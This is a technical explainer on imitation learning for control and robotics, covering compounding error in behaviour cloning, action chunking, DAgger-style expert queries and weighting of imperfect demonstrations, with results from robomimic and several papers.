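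The result applies to "simple" policies, which respond smoothly to the current state, have no memory, and add either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. A standard network trained with squared error roughly fits this description. The result holds for any training algorithm that uses only the recordings, including inverse RL and offline RL (RL on a fixed dataset).

In the proof, the learner is given one of two possible machines and cannot tell which. Each machine's state has two parts, which can be called drift and sway. Drift is always zero in the recordings that the learner would have to use to tell the machines apart. Both machines and both experts look identical in those recordings, which also don't show how the expert would react to drift.

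To match the recordings, the learner has to copy the expert's reaction to sway. This removes a link between sway and drift that had kept the first machine stable on its own. The learner's reaction to drift, $a$, remains a guess. In one instance of the construction, a drift of $x$ turns into the following amount one step later:

$$\text{machine 1: } (1.4 + a)\,x \qquad\qquad \text{machine 2: } (-0.9 + a)\,x$$

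The first machine's expert uses $a = -1.4$ and the second's uses $a = 0.9$. Each removes the drift in one step. But for any single $a$ the learner chooses, the two machines' multipliers differ by 2.3, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1, and the drift grows on at least one machine. The best compromise, $a = -0.25$, gives multipliers of 1.15 and −1.15. One millimetre of drift then becomes more than a metre in 50 steps.

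Half of the rollouts start in a different region, where the expert's action is a complicated function of the state. The learner makes a small, ordinary prediction error there, which causes the initial drift by pushing the machine slightly off course. Doing nothing would keep either machine stable but would not imitate the expert. A learner that knew how its machine responds to actions could rule out the dangerous values of $a$.

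In a simulation of this kind of system, a policy trained by ordinary behavior cloning performed worse in rollouts as training went on, even though its validation loss fell. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and random actions eventually outperformed every learned policy.

The researchers built this worst case on purpose. In Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, the clones coped well with longer tasks. Still, the proof shows that a low prediction error and a stable machine are not enough to trust a clone. The guarantees are even worse if the machine is unstable without control. In some unstable systems with many state variables, the error of any policy learned from recordings alone can double at every step, however complex the policy is.

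### Chunks, random choices and wider data

With action chunking, the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries them all out before it observes the state again. A cloned policy's drift grows because the policy reacts to it wrongly, and during a chunk the policy does not react. If a stable machine left alone loses 20% of its drift per step, only 17% remains after a chunk of eight actions. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks keep the learned policy stable if the system is stable without feedback. A robot balancing a pole does not meet that condition and would drop the pole during a long chunk. Chunking also delays reactions to unexpected events, by up to 0.4 seconds for a chunk of eight at 20 actions a second.

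A diffusion policy begins with random numbers and refines them in several passes into an action. Engineers usually choose it because, like a mixture, it can represent several ways of doing a task. Simchowitz and colleagues argue that it may help even when the expert has only one way. In their example, a machine multiplies its drift at every step by either $\rho$ or $-\rho$, and the learner knows the size but not the sign. If $\rho = 1.2$, a policy that adds or subtracts 1.2 times the drift at each step, with equal probability, will cancel the drift completely half the time, after which the drift stays at zero. The chance that any drift remains after five steps is 3%, although in those cases it has grown 80-fold. The average action under this policy is always zero, so a network that predicts only the average action could not learn it.

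A diffusion policy can represent such a strategy but is not guaranteed to learn it. In the simulation, diffusion policies did better than ordinary cloning, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight improved them further. The theory is less settled for diffusion policies than for simple ones. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that a broad class of random policies still does worse in operation than on the recordings, though the large errors may be confined to rare rollouts.

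Better data addresses the problem more directly. The proof with two machines works only because the recordings never contain drift. If the expert's states are spread out in every direction, the recordings show how the expert reacts to drift, so the learner doesn't have to guess. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning then avoids exponential growth in error, even on a machine that is unstable without control, as long as the expert keeps it stable and both the expert's and the learner's policies are smooth.

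A careful expert doesn't produce such data naturally, so Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise to the actions in some demonstrations. The noise pushes the machine off course, the expert brings it back, and the recording stores the expert's intended action without the noise. This serves the same purpose as Pomerleau's shifted camera images, but needs no formula for how the view changes. With too little noise, the data still covers a narrow range of situations, while too much can make the expert fail or damage the machine.

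### Skilled operators and more recordings

In the study by Mandlekar and colleagues that produced the robomimic benchmark, skilled operators gave better demonstrations than clumsy ones, even though clumsy operators wander more and so produce wider data. Six people, two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, remotely operated simulated robot arms and each gave 50 demonstrations per task. The table shows success rates for clones of each pair on Square and on Can, in which the arm moves a drinks can to a bin.

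| 100 demonstrations from | Can, no memory | Can, with memory | Square, no memory | Square, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inexperienced operators | 57% | 92% | 22% | 39% |
| Two adequate operators | 72% | 95% | 27% | 45% |
| Two experienced operators | 83% | 99% | 59% | 66% |

Clumsiness differs from added noise because it affects the labels. When an operator misses the nut, the recording labels the miss as the right action. The less skilled operators also took longer, so their clones had longer demonstrations to copy.

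Adding the inexperienced pair's 100 demonstrations to the experienced pair's 100 lowered success on Square from 59% to 47% for the network without memory, but raised it from 66% to 73% for the network with memory. The network with memory reached 84% when trained on 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator, so the poorer demonstrations helped it, but less than good ones. Poorer demonstrations can be given less weight in training if someone can identify them.

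More data helped more on harder tasks. On Can, and on the even easier task of lifting a cube, a fifth of the recordings (40 to 60 demonstrations) gave success rates of 75% to 100%. On Square and Transport, cutting the data to a half or a fifth reduced success substantially. On a real arm, policies trained on 200 demonstrations per task lifted a cube in 97% of attempts and moved a can in 73%, but assembled a small frame and hung a tool on it in only 3%.

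These figures date from 2021, and newer policies may do better. The recordings are still in use. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) tests a newer kind of policy on 900 demonstrations from the same six operators.

### Validation loss and success

In most supervised learning, an engineer keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data. For cloning, this can be a disastrous rule. Mandlekar and colleagues set aside 30% of one operator's recordings and trained on the rest:

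| Task | Success of the best checkpoint | Success of the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 80.7% | 2.7% |
| Transport | 64.0% | 0.7% |

The validation loss was lowest between passes 100 and 300 out of 2,000, then rose substantially while the success rate kept climbing. The loss probably rose because the network became more confident. Log loss heavily penalizes a confident network when a held-out action differs from its prediction, even if both actions would have worked.

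In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, validation loss fell as the rollouts got worse. The loss can therefore be misleading in either direction, so an engineer can't correct for it just by training longer or stopping earlier. In the tasks Mandlekar and colleagues tested, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, or the last one, gave a success rate 10% to 100% lower than the best checkpoint's.

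Rollouts are a better guide, but they are noisy. Mandlekar and colleagues ran each checkpoint 50 times and reported the highest success rate from each training run. If 40 checkpoints all had a true success rate of 80%, the best of them would score around 90% by luck. This probably inflates their figures somewhat, but it affects all groups of operators alike and is far too small to explain the gap between 80.7% and 2.7%. An engineer can get an unbiased figure by running the chosen checkpoint again from new starting situations. Running 50 rollouts per checkpoint may be impractical on a real robot, so it makes sense to compare a few widely spaced checkpoints in a simulator first.

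### When cloning is enough

Cloning is most likely to work when the learner sees what the expert saw, the expert is consistent, the recordings include small deviations and their correction, and a typical error does little lasting damage. The last condition often matters more than the length of the task. The 900 robomimic demonstrations average 194 steps. If any error caused failure, a clone with a 1% error rate per step would finish only 14% of tasks of that length, and finishing 90% would require an error rate of about 0.05%. The clones that succeeded nearly every time on the Can task almost certainly made small errors that did not cause failure.

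An engineer can easily test for compounding error by dividing the task into quarters, starting the clone at the beginning of each quarter in states taken from the recordings, and measuring how often it completes that quarter. If it completes each quarter 95% of the time, it should complete the whole task about 81% of the time. If it completes the whole task much less often, it is ending quarters in states that make the next quarter harder, even when it appears to have succeeded.

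The engineer can also measure the clone's distance from the nearest recorded state during a rollout. If the distance stays level, the clone is correcting its own errors. A distance that grows by a similar factor at each step matches the example with two machines. Another test is to push the system slightly off course and check whether the clone returns. A policy that does well in undisturbed rollouts but never recovers from a push is likely to fail when real conditions differ slightly from the recorded ones.

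Large swings in success rate between neighbouring checkpoints are also a warning sign. Mandlekar and colleagues saw them on the harder tasks even late in training, when performance seemed to have levelled off. A team that tests only one checkpoint may therefore overrate or underrate the method by chance.

If the clone fails in situations that the recordings cover, more demonstrations, a mixture output or a larger network may fix it. If it fails after drifting away from those situations, chunking and added noise are the natural next steps. More recordings of flawless performance will help little in that case, because they don't show how the expert would respond to the clone's mistakes.

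## Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

If the expert is available to answer questions, the engineer can let the learner make its own mistakes, such as driving to the edge of the road, and then ask the expert what to do there. The standard method is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011.

### The procedure

1. Record some demonstrations and train a first policy on them by behaviour cloning.
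2. Let the current policy act, and save the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add these state-action pairs to all the earlier data and retrain the policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The learner's actions determine which states enter the data, and the expert's actions provide all the labels. Step 4 keeps the old data because each new policy reaches somewhat different states, and a policy trained only on the latest batch could lose the ability to handle states from earlier batches. Step 5 matters because the theory guarantees that at least one policy in the series is good, but not necessarily the last one.

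The expert can also share control during step 2. In round $i$, the learner executes the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$, for example $0.5^{\,i-1}$. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the data with states that a better policy would never reach. The expert's share has to shrink towards zero over the rounds, because states reached with the expert's help differ from those the learner will reach alone.

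### Recoverability

DAgger's guarantee depends on how much expected return a single mistake loses if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This loss is the difference between the expected return when the expert acts from a given state onwards and the expected return when the learner first takes a wrong action there and the expert does the rest. The recoverability parameter $u$ is the largest such loss over all actions and all states the learner can reach. A small $u$ means that the expert could recover from any single mistake with little loss of return.

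Holding straight after the van had drifted a metre to the right lost about 380 points, because the policy that continued the drive often crashed. An expert who took over after the same mistake might lose only 2 points. On a mountain road with no barrier, the mistake could lose every remaining point no matter who took over.

Let $\epsilon$ be the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert in the states that the learner itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that over $T$ steps

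$$\text{cost of learner} \le \text{cost of expert} + u\,T\,\epsilon$$

The proof compares a series of rollouts in which the expert takes over one step earlier each time. The learner takes all $T$ actions in the first rollout, the expert takes the last action in the second, and so on until the expert takes them all. In each pair of consecutive rollouts, the learner reaches a state by itself, the learner acts there in one rollout and the expert in the other, and the expert finishes both. On average the two actions differ with probability $\epsilon$, and a difference worsens the result by at most $u$. Adding up the $T$ comparisons gives a bound of $uT\epsilon$.

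With 1,000 steps and a 1% error rate, the learner loses at most 20 points more than the expert if $u$ is 2. If $u$ is 1,000, the bound is 10,000 points, which is more than the learner could lose and no better than the quadratic bound for cloning.

DAgger makes $\epsilon$ small by training on the learner's own states. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, one of the policies has an error rate close to that of the best single policy for all the states collected. *Physical AI* notes that this result assumes the learner can achieve a low loss on those states and does not guarantee good performance from limited data. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss (one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), which neural networks generally don't have.

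### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off anywhere. A human supplied the correct steering for each image, and the learner was a linear function of the image's 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labels. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the human's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. SMILe, an earlier interactive method that chooses at random among several policies as it drives, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. The theory would suggest that a 1,000-step lap needs far more rounds than that.

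In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. Its Mario always jumped well before an obstacle, so the clone's Mario got stuck once it was pressed up against one. More recordings of the planner didn't help. DAgger's learner also got stuck at first, but the planner then labelled those states and the learner learned to escape them. It travelled an average of 2,980 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250. Letting the planner share control, with its share halving every round, raised the average slightly to 3,030, probably because the early data contained fewer near-identical pictures of Mario standing against a wall. Part of the remaining gap may come from the planner's access to information the learner lacks, an advantage DAgger does not remove.

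The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the program reads a word letter by letter and uses each guess to help read the next. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy, cloning with the correct previous letter gave 83.6%, and DAgger gave 85.5%. Only 26 of the program's 154 inputs depend on its own earlier output, so a mistake changes the next situation very little.

### Is asking really better than watching?

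Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, proved that querying the expert doesn't help in the worst case. They studied tasks with a limited number of states $|S|$, where knowing the right action in one state reveals nothing about any other. With $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, every learner has some task on which it loses at least about $|S|H^2/N$ points, even if it can query the expert throughout. Plain cloning of a deterministic expert already achieves this rate. The learner doesn't know what the expert would do in states it never saw, and in the worst case a wrong guess there ruins the rest of the episode. Knowing exactly how the environment responds to actions reduces the worst-case loss by a factor of at least $\sqrt{H}$, so an accurate simulator can help more than a queryable expert in these tasks.

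The worst case includes tasks with permanent mistakes, where nobody would expect corrections to help much. But the paper in which Foster and colleagues analyze cloning also has a result for recoverable tasks. They construct one with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, where a single mistake loses at most 1 point. Every algorithm, with or without queries, still loses at least a constant times $H/n$ points after $n$ episodes, and cloning with log loss matches this bound.

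For example, suppose one drive in 100 takes place entirely in fog, and nothing the expert does in clear weather reveals how it drives in fog. After 100 drives, there is a 37% chance that the learner has never encountered fog, whether it was watching or driving. In that case it has to guess how to drive in fog, and if it guesses wrong, it loses a point at every step of a foggy drive, even though the expert could easily repair each mistake.

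If the learner could deliberately drive into a fog bank and ask the expert there, one query would answer the question. Foster and colleagues prove that such deliberate exploration can beat cloning by an arbitrarily large factor. DAgger doesn't explore this way because it only asks about states its policy happens to reach.

Their result also allows that DAgger can still outperform cloning when the learner has a separate policy for every time step. The bound for cloning is then larger than the bound for DAgger by a factor of about $H/u$, or 50 for a 100-step task with $u = 2$. Most practical systems use the same network at every step, so this exception rarely applies. The result also assumes realizability, which is a more important limitation because this assumption usually fails when a small network copies a large one.

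### Learners that cannot copy the expert

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that interaction is most useful when the learner cannot represent what the expert does but can still represent how good each action is.

In one of their examples, the learner sees a string of zeros and ones. The expert applies a complicated rule to the string to pick one of two actions, but both are equally good, and only a third action is bad. To copy the expert, the learner has to know the rule. With a 20-digit string, there are so many possible rules that specifying one takes more than a million bits. The expert's Q-values are 0.5 for either good action and 0 for the bad one, whichever rule the expert uses.

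Their algorithm, OVI, uses the fact that the learner's shortfall in return can be written in terms of the expert's Q-values:

$$\text{shortfall} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q_h(s_h, a_h^{\text{expert}}) - Q_h(s_h, a_h^{\text{learner}})\,\right]$$

The states $s_h$ are those the learner reaches. The learner sees no rewards and doesn't know $Q$, but it has a set of candidate value functions that includes the right one. If its shortfall is small under every candidate, it is also small under the true $Q$. OVI therefore does the following for each time step in turn:

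1. Run the policy learned for the earlier steps many times, and ask the expert for an action in each state reached.
2. Give all actions equal probability.
3. Find the candidate value function under which the expert's answers beat the current policy by the most.
4. Multiply each action's probability by $e^{\eta Q}$, where $Q$ is the value under that candidate and $\eta$ sets the step size, and rescale. With $\eta = 1$ and values of 1 and 0, two equally likely actions become 73% and 27% likely.
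5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, average the resulting policies, and move on to the next time step.

The number of queries OVI needs depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions, not on how complicated the expert's policy is. It can still be very large. The proven bound grows with the fifth power of the horizon, and halving the permitted shortfall multiplies it by 16. A variant reduces that factor to 4 for queries but not for rollouts.

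Recordings are not enough for this approach. Suppose two roads lead to town and the expert always takes the left one. Both roads have the same Q-value, because the expert would also get to town from the right one, so a learner that relies only on values takes each road half the time. The right road has a junction that appears in no recording, where the learner guesses wrong half the time. It gets lost in a quarter of its drives, however many recordings it has, but a single query at the junction would fix this. Viano and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a broad class of value-based methods. A learner could instead clone the expert's choice of road. But they also prove that when there are many different starting points, any offline method needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states, even with a horizon of two steps and only two candidate value functions.

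To test the idea, they trained experts with two hidden layers of 64 units each on four standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. They then trained learners with between 2 and 64 units per layer. In the main comparison, each method had 10 expert demonstrations or 10 rounds of labelled learner rollouts. They repeated every run with 50 random seeds. With 64 units per layer, cloning and DAgger both did well on all four tasks, but both got worse as the learner shrank. OVI did best overall and still performed well with 2 units per layer.

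The experiment supports the theory but doesn't test it exactly, because the researchers used a simplified version of OVI with one policy for all time steps. This version worked better when they mixed the expert's states with the learner's. On two of the tasks, methods that learned values did better whether or not they could query the expert, and on the other two, interactive methods did better whether or not they learned values. Whether OVI works for language models is still unknown.

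OVI isn't suitable if the learner must act like the expert as well as match its results. In a small artificial task, OVI matched the expert's return much sooner than DAgger, but its behaviour never became more like the expert's.

### Who decides when the expert steps in

A program can label every state, but people find this hard because they have to say what they would do while something else is driving. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains that people steer using feedback from the vehicle. If their steering has no effect, or takes effect only some of the time, the car seems to respond late and they tend to overcorrect. Pilots can make an aircraft oscillate in the same way.

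In HG-DAgger (short for "human-gated DAgger"), the person watches the learner drive, takes over when it gets into trouble, and keeps control until the car is safe again. Only the person's actions during these takeovers become new labels. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with a parked car about every 30 metres, both in simulation and with a real car avoiding simulated obstacles. Every method started from a clone trained on 10,000 labels and collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than cloning or DAgger, as measured by collisions and road departures. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. The human's share of control fell from 85% in its first round to 44% in its fifth, and the researchers suspect that the person's growing sense of lag in the controls spoiled the labels.

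A human takeover works only if the person can recognise danger and react in time. It also requires constant attention, so one person can't supervise many robots. The alternative is for the learner to ask for help. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let a robot do so for either of two reasons:

- The state is novel. The researchers train several policies on different samples of the data and measure how much their actions disagree.
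- The state is risky. A separate network estimates the robot's chance of finishing the task from there.

A robot that asked for help only in novel situations would not ask in familiar ones that demand precision, such as placing an object on a crowded shelf. Once the supervisor takes over, they keep control until the robot's proposed actions are close to their own and the estimated risk is below its median. This test is stricter than the one for asking for help, so control doesn't switch back and forth.

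*TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies the timing of these requests as a key factor in how useful the labels are, and adjusts that timing using the expert's feedback. If the expert takes over too early, the labels mostly show things the learner could already do, while a takeover that comes too late yields labels that show emergency manoeuvres, or recovery may no longer be possible.

### Spending a limited budget

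Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of interventions, $L$ is the time lost in switching control over and back, and $I$ is the number of actions the supervisor takes per intervention. Suppose switching costs as much time as 20 actions. Ten interventions of 5 actions each then cost 250, while two of 25 actions cost 90, and both produce 50 labels. Fewer and longer interventions are cheaper per label, although they cover fewer kinds of trouble.

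In ThriftyDAgger, the supervisor chooses how often the robot should ask for help. If the supervisor chooses 1% of time steps, the program sets both thresholds at the 99th percentile of the scores in states the robot has already visited. Either threshold can trigger a request, so the actual rate could be nearly 2%. In one study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a concentration task. The robots performed 80% better than with the next best method, and the people did 58% better on their own task.

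With any of these methods, it makes sense to start from a clone, as Kelly and colleagues did, because with an untrained policy the expert spends time labeling states that will never come up again. If the learner stays in one place for hundreds of frames, one or two labels are enough. The learner should also need fewer labels as it improves. In the last round of HG-DAgger, the driver had so few reasons to take over that the researchers collected fewer labels than planned.

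### Where corrections go wrong

Poor performance caused by bad labels is easy to mistake for a weak learner. A simple check is to show human experts some states from their own demonstrations, without giving them control, and compare the actions they say they would take with the ones they took at the time. If the two differ widely, letting the experts take over from the learner will probably give better data than asking them for labels.

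Some states are so far from normal that the expert has no good advice. Hoque and colleagues note that people struggle to judge the right action in situations they would never get into themselves, at least without taking control and trying. A driver who has never been in a skid may confidently recommend the wrong thing. Letting the expert intervene sooner, or giving it a larger share of control in the early rounds, keeps the learner out of most such states. It is best to leave out labels from states the learner could no longer recover from, since fitting them uses some of its capacity and can't improve the result.

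The learner's rate of disagreement with the expert helps locate the problem. If it stays high even on the training data, the learner may be too simple or may lack an input the expert uses, or the labels may contradict each other. If it is low on the training data but high on new rollouts, further rounds should help. If it is low on both and the return is still poor, probably either nobody could recover from the few remaining mistakes or the expert is not very good.

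DAgger trains the learner to match the expert's actions, and OVI trains it to match the expert's reward, so neither trains it to surpass a mediocre expert, however many queries it makes. If the expert also reports how much worse each alternative action would be, the learner can concentrate on the mistakes that matter. Foster and colleagues prove that such reports can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed, but only if the expert gives them in the states the learner reaches. The learner needs a reward to learn reliably which actions are better than the expert's, and it can combine that reward with takeovers. *Physical AI* recommends considering rewards when expert actions are expensive but results are easy to check.

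## Demonstrators who make mistakes

DAgger, OVI and ordinary cloning all treat the expert's action as the right answer. Real experts miss turns and hold outdated beliefs, and a large collection of recordings usually mixes careful and careless work. The engineer has to decide how much weight to give each recorded choice, and the right weight depends on the kind of mistake the expert makes.

### Knowledge and deliberateness

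Hao, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning*, describe an expert's competence with two numbers. Knowledgeability, $\lambda$, measures how close the expert's beliefs are to the truth, and deliberateness, $\beta$, measures how reliably the expert acts on those beliefs. A delivery driver who knows the quickest route but often misses the turning has high knowledgeability and low deliberateness. A driver who always follows the planned route exactly, though it stopped being the quickest years ago, has high deliberateness and low knowledgeability.

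In the model, the expert's belief $v(a)$ about the value of option $a$ is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of $1/\lambda$. The expert then chooses by a softmax rule:

$$P(\text{expert chooses } a) = \frac{e^{\beta v(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta v(b)}}$$

With $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and with a large $\beta$ the expert nearly always picks the option it believes is best. The learner combines the demonstrations with its own experience by Bayes' rule:

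$$P(\text{values} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{values}) \times P(\text{expert's choices} \mid \text{values}) \times P(\text{rewards seen} \mid \text{values})$$

### How many trials a demonstration is worth

Suppose one of two options, A and B, is better by 1 point, and each is equally likely to be the better one. An expert with a correct belief and a $\beta$ of 1 picks the better option 73% of the time, so a choice of A is 2.7 times as likely if A is better as if B is better. Independent pieces of evidence add up in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). Each choice of A adds $\beta$ to the log-odds that A is better and each choice of B subtracts $\beta$, so only the number of A choices minus the number of B choices matters.

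The learner can also try the options itself. If each reward varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, trying each option once adds the observed difference in reward, B minus A, to the log-odds that B is better. This difference averages 1 when B is better.

Three choices of A by this expert give log-odds of 3, or odds of about 20 to 1. B is still better about one time in 21, and the learner then needs about three pairs of trials, on average, to get back to even odds. If the learner overrates the expert's care by a factor of three, taking $\beta$ to be 3 instead of 1, it starts from log-odds of 9 and needs about nine pairs.

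The calculation changes if the expert's belief may be wrong. Suppose the expert bases every choice on a single belief that is right 80% of the time. Seeing more choices makes the learner surer of what the expert believes, but no surer that the belief is true.

| Net choices of A | Odds for A, $\beta = 1$, belief certainly right | Odds for A if the learner assumes $\beta = 3$ | Odds for A, $\beta = 1$, belief right 80% of the time |
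|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 8,100 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | $10^{13}$ to 1 | 4.0 to 1 |

In the last column, the odds never pass 4 to 1 (a log-odds of 1.4). One or two pairs of trials would on average outweigh a thousand demonstrations. A second expert who independently formed the same belief could raise the odds to 16 to 1, and so provide far more evidence than further recordings of the first.

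### The bandit experiments

Hao and colleagues tested the approach on bandits, tasks in which a learner repeatedly chooses among the same options and receives noisy rewards. One bandit had 5 unrelated options, and the other had 20 options described by 5 features. The learners started with 10 demonstrations, each with the reward it earned, and then made 1,000 choices of their own. The researchers measured regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option, and averaged it over 100 runs.

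One learner ignored the demonstrations. A second used the rewards in them but assumed the expert had chosen at random, and it did only slightly better than the first, however good the expert was. A third also treated the choices as evidence, and its regret was much lower. Its advantage grew as the expert chose more deliberately and shrank as the expert's knowledge got worse. This makes sense because ten noisy rewards give little information about 20 options, while ten choices by a careful expert point to a few of them. The paper's bound on regret also depends on how many different options the expert chose and on the probability that the best option is not among them.

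The third learner kept its advantage when the researchers gave it a wrong $\beta$, anywhere from 1 to 20 when the true value was 10. It also did so when the expert did not follow the softmax rule at all. This is reassuring, but a learner with 1,000 trials can spare a few, while a robot that can attempt a task only 20 times could not spare the nine pairs in the example.

### Measuring competence

A more deliberate expert acts more consistently when the same situation comes up again. In the two-option example, an expert who picks the same option 73% of the time has a $\beta$ of 1, and one who does so 95% of the time has a $\beta$ of 3. If the engineer does not know how large a difference the expert sees between the options, they can infer only the product of $\beta$ and that difference, because an expert who wavers may be careless or may think the choice hardly matters.

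Hao and colleagues estimate $\beta$ in two ways. The first uses the recorded rewards to estimate each option's value, then finds the $\beta$ that makes the expert's choices most likely. This method worked less well for very deliberate experts, who rarely try the other options and so leave little data about them. The second sets $\beta$ in inverse proportion to the entropy of the choices, which measures how evenly the expert spread them over the options. Both methods gave much lower regret than ignoring the demonstrations.

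Knowledge is harder to measure. A single task provides only one belief to compare with the truth, and Hao and colleagues conclude that $\lambda$ can hardly be estimated from it. An engineer can instead give the expert other tasks with known answers. If the expert gets 40 of 50 right, their estimated accuracy is 80%, give or take 6 points, provided that the test tasks resemble the real one. Consistent choices don't show that an expert is knowledgeable, because a driver with an outdated map can consistently take the wrong route.

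### Sorting mixed recordings

Many projects lack a single expert and have only recordings of uneven quality. The main methods for handling these recordings differ in what the engineer needs to know.

| Method | What it needs | When it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | A score or rule that identifies good recordings | The rule discards recoveries or leaves too little data |
| Discriminator weights | A small set of recordings known to be good | Good behaviour looks unlike the known set |
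| Skill estimates | Who made each recording | Many people make the same mistake |
| Language critiques | A small good set, and accurate comments on every step | The comments are wrong |

Sorting is not always necessary. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, Li, Xu and colleagues cloned experts on four simulated robot tasks, using one expert run per task plus one of two kinds of extra data. The first kind was a million steps from the expert's own training history, much of it close to expert quality. The second was 15 more runs, five of them labelled with random actions. Scores run from 0% for random behaviour to 100% for the expert.

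| Training method | With training history | With partly random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the one expert run only | 38% | 38% |
| Pooling everything | 92% | 35% |
| DWBC, an earlier weighting method | 44% | 62% |
| ISW-BC, the paper's weighting method | 94% | 69% |

With the training history, pooling did nearly as well as the best weighting method and more than twice as well as DWBC. With partly random labels, pooling did slightly worse on average than cloning the one run. It still helped in two of the four tasks but did much worse in the other two, with the return on Hopper falling from 2,468 to 558.

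Li and colleagues also prove that more data does not always fix the problem. In the worst case, pooling loses an amount proportional to the share of non-expert data times the difference in return between the two sources. If 90% of the recordings come from a source that earns 100 points less than the expert, the clone can lose about 90 points, however many recordings there are.

ISW-BC avoids this loss by giving each state-action pair a weight:

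1. Train a classifier (the discriminator) to distinguish the known expert data from the whole pool. Let $c$ be the probability it gives to "expert" for a pair.
2. Give the pair a weight of $c/(1-c)$. A pair that is twice as common in the expert data as in the pool gets $c = 2/3$ and a weight of 2. One that is a tenth as common gets a weight of 0.1.
3. Clone the whole pool, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.

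The discriminator has to generalise. If it memorises the expert data, it gives every other pair a weight of zero, and Li and colleagues show that this gives the same result as cloning the expert data alone. One warning sign is that nearly all the weight falls on the recordings the engineer already knew to be good.

### When filtering removes useful variety

A discriminator measures how similar an action is to the expert's, which is different from how good the action is. If a clumsy operator knocks a nut aside and then retrieves it, the demonstration contains one bad action and a useful recovery. The discriminator gives the recovery a low score too, because the expert was never in that position.

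Adding recordings that resemble the expert's can also hurt on tasks with several good strategies. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared methods on BlockPush, where a robot arm can push two blocks into two target zones in several ways. Cloning a small expert set succeeded 34.4% of the time. Three methods that add other recordings according to their likeness to the expert all did worse. DWBC succeeded 26.0% of the time and DemoDICE 3.6%. ILID, which selects behaviour that leads to states like the expert's, reached 28.4%. The weakness depends on the task, since DemoDICE raised success from 54.8% to 82.0% on Box-Close, where the robot puts a lid on a box.

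Yang and colleagues also tested how strict a filter should be. They started with a mixed set of demonstrations, with no expert set identified, and used a rule to label each action good or bad. They then kept only stretches with a certain number of consecutive good actions. In the Sweep task, the robot sweeps a block sideways to a target. The success rates are for plain cloning.

| Good actions in a row required | Sweep: share of kept data from the expert | Sweep: success | Box-Close: share of kept data from the expert | Box-Close: success |
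|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 53% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 34% | 65% | 49% | 55% |
| 5 | 52% | 73% | 68% | 87% |
| 10 | 84% | 95% | 87% | 85% |

On Sweep, the strictest filter was clearly the best. On Box-Close, going from five to ten made no real difference. The filter worked on stretches of a recording, so it could also keep the good part of a flawed one.

Discarding whole demonstrators can hurt performance more. On robomimic's nut task, the clone with memory scored 12 points higher when trained on recordings from all six operators than when trained on only the best two. The smaller set is a third of the size, which probably explains part of the gap, but an engineer should still compare the filtered clone with one trained on everything before deleting any recordings.

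### Estimating each person's skill

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, need no scores and no expert set, only a record of who made each demonstration. Their method, ILEED, learns a policy $\pi^*$ and an expertise level $\rho$ between 0 and 1 for each person at the same time. When there are $K$ possible actions, it assumes that person $i$ acts as follows:

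$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i}{K}$$

A person with expertise $\rho_i$ follows the ideal policy that fraction of the time and acts at random otherwise. With four actions, someone with an expertise of 0.9 takes any particular wrong action 2.5% of the time, and someone with 0.2 takes it 20% of the time. An action that contradicts the policy therefore adds 3.7 to the loss if the first person took it and 1.6 if the second did. Training moves the policy towards the actions of the more skilled people, and the improved policy gives better estimates of who is skilled.

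Estimating each demonstrator's skill can work even when most demonstrators are unskilled, because random actions do not match one another. In a grid world with moving obstacles, Beliaev and colleagues used one competent demonstrator and nine who acted almost entirely at random. Their method, ILEED, scored 0.91 out of 1, while ordinary cloning scored 0.18. But cloning scored only 0.63 when all ten were competent, so the skill estimates don't explain the whole difference. On chess endgames, ILEED correctly ranked five groups of players by strength without seeing their ratings.

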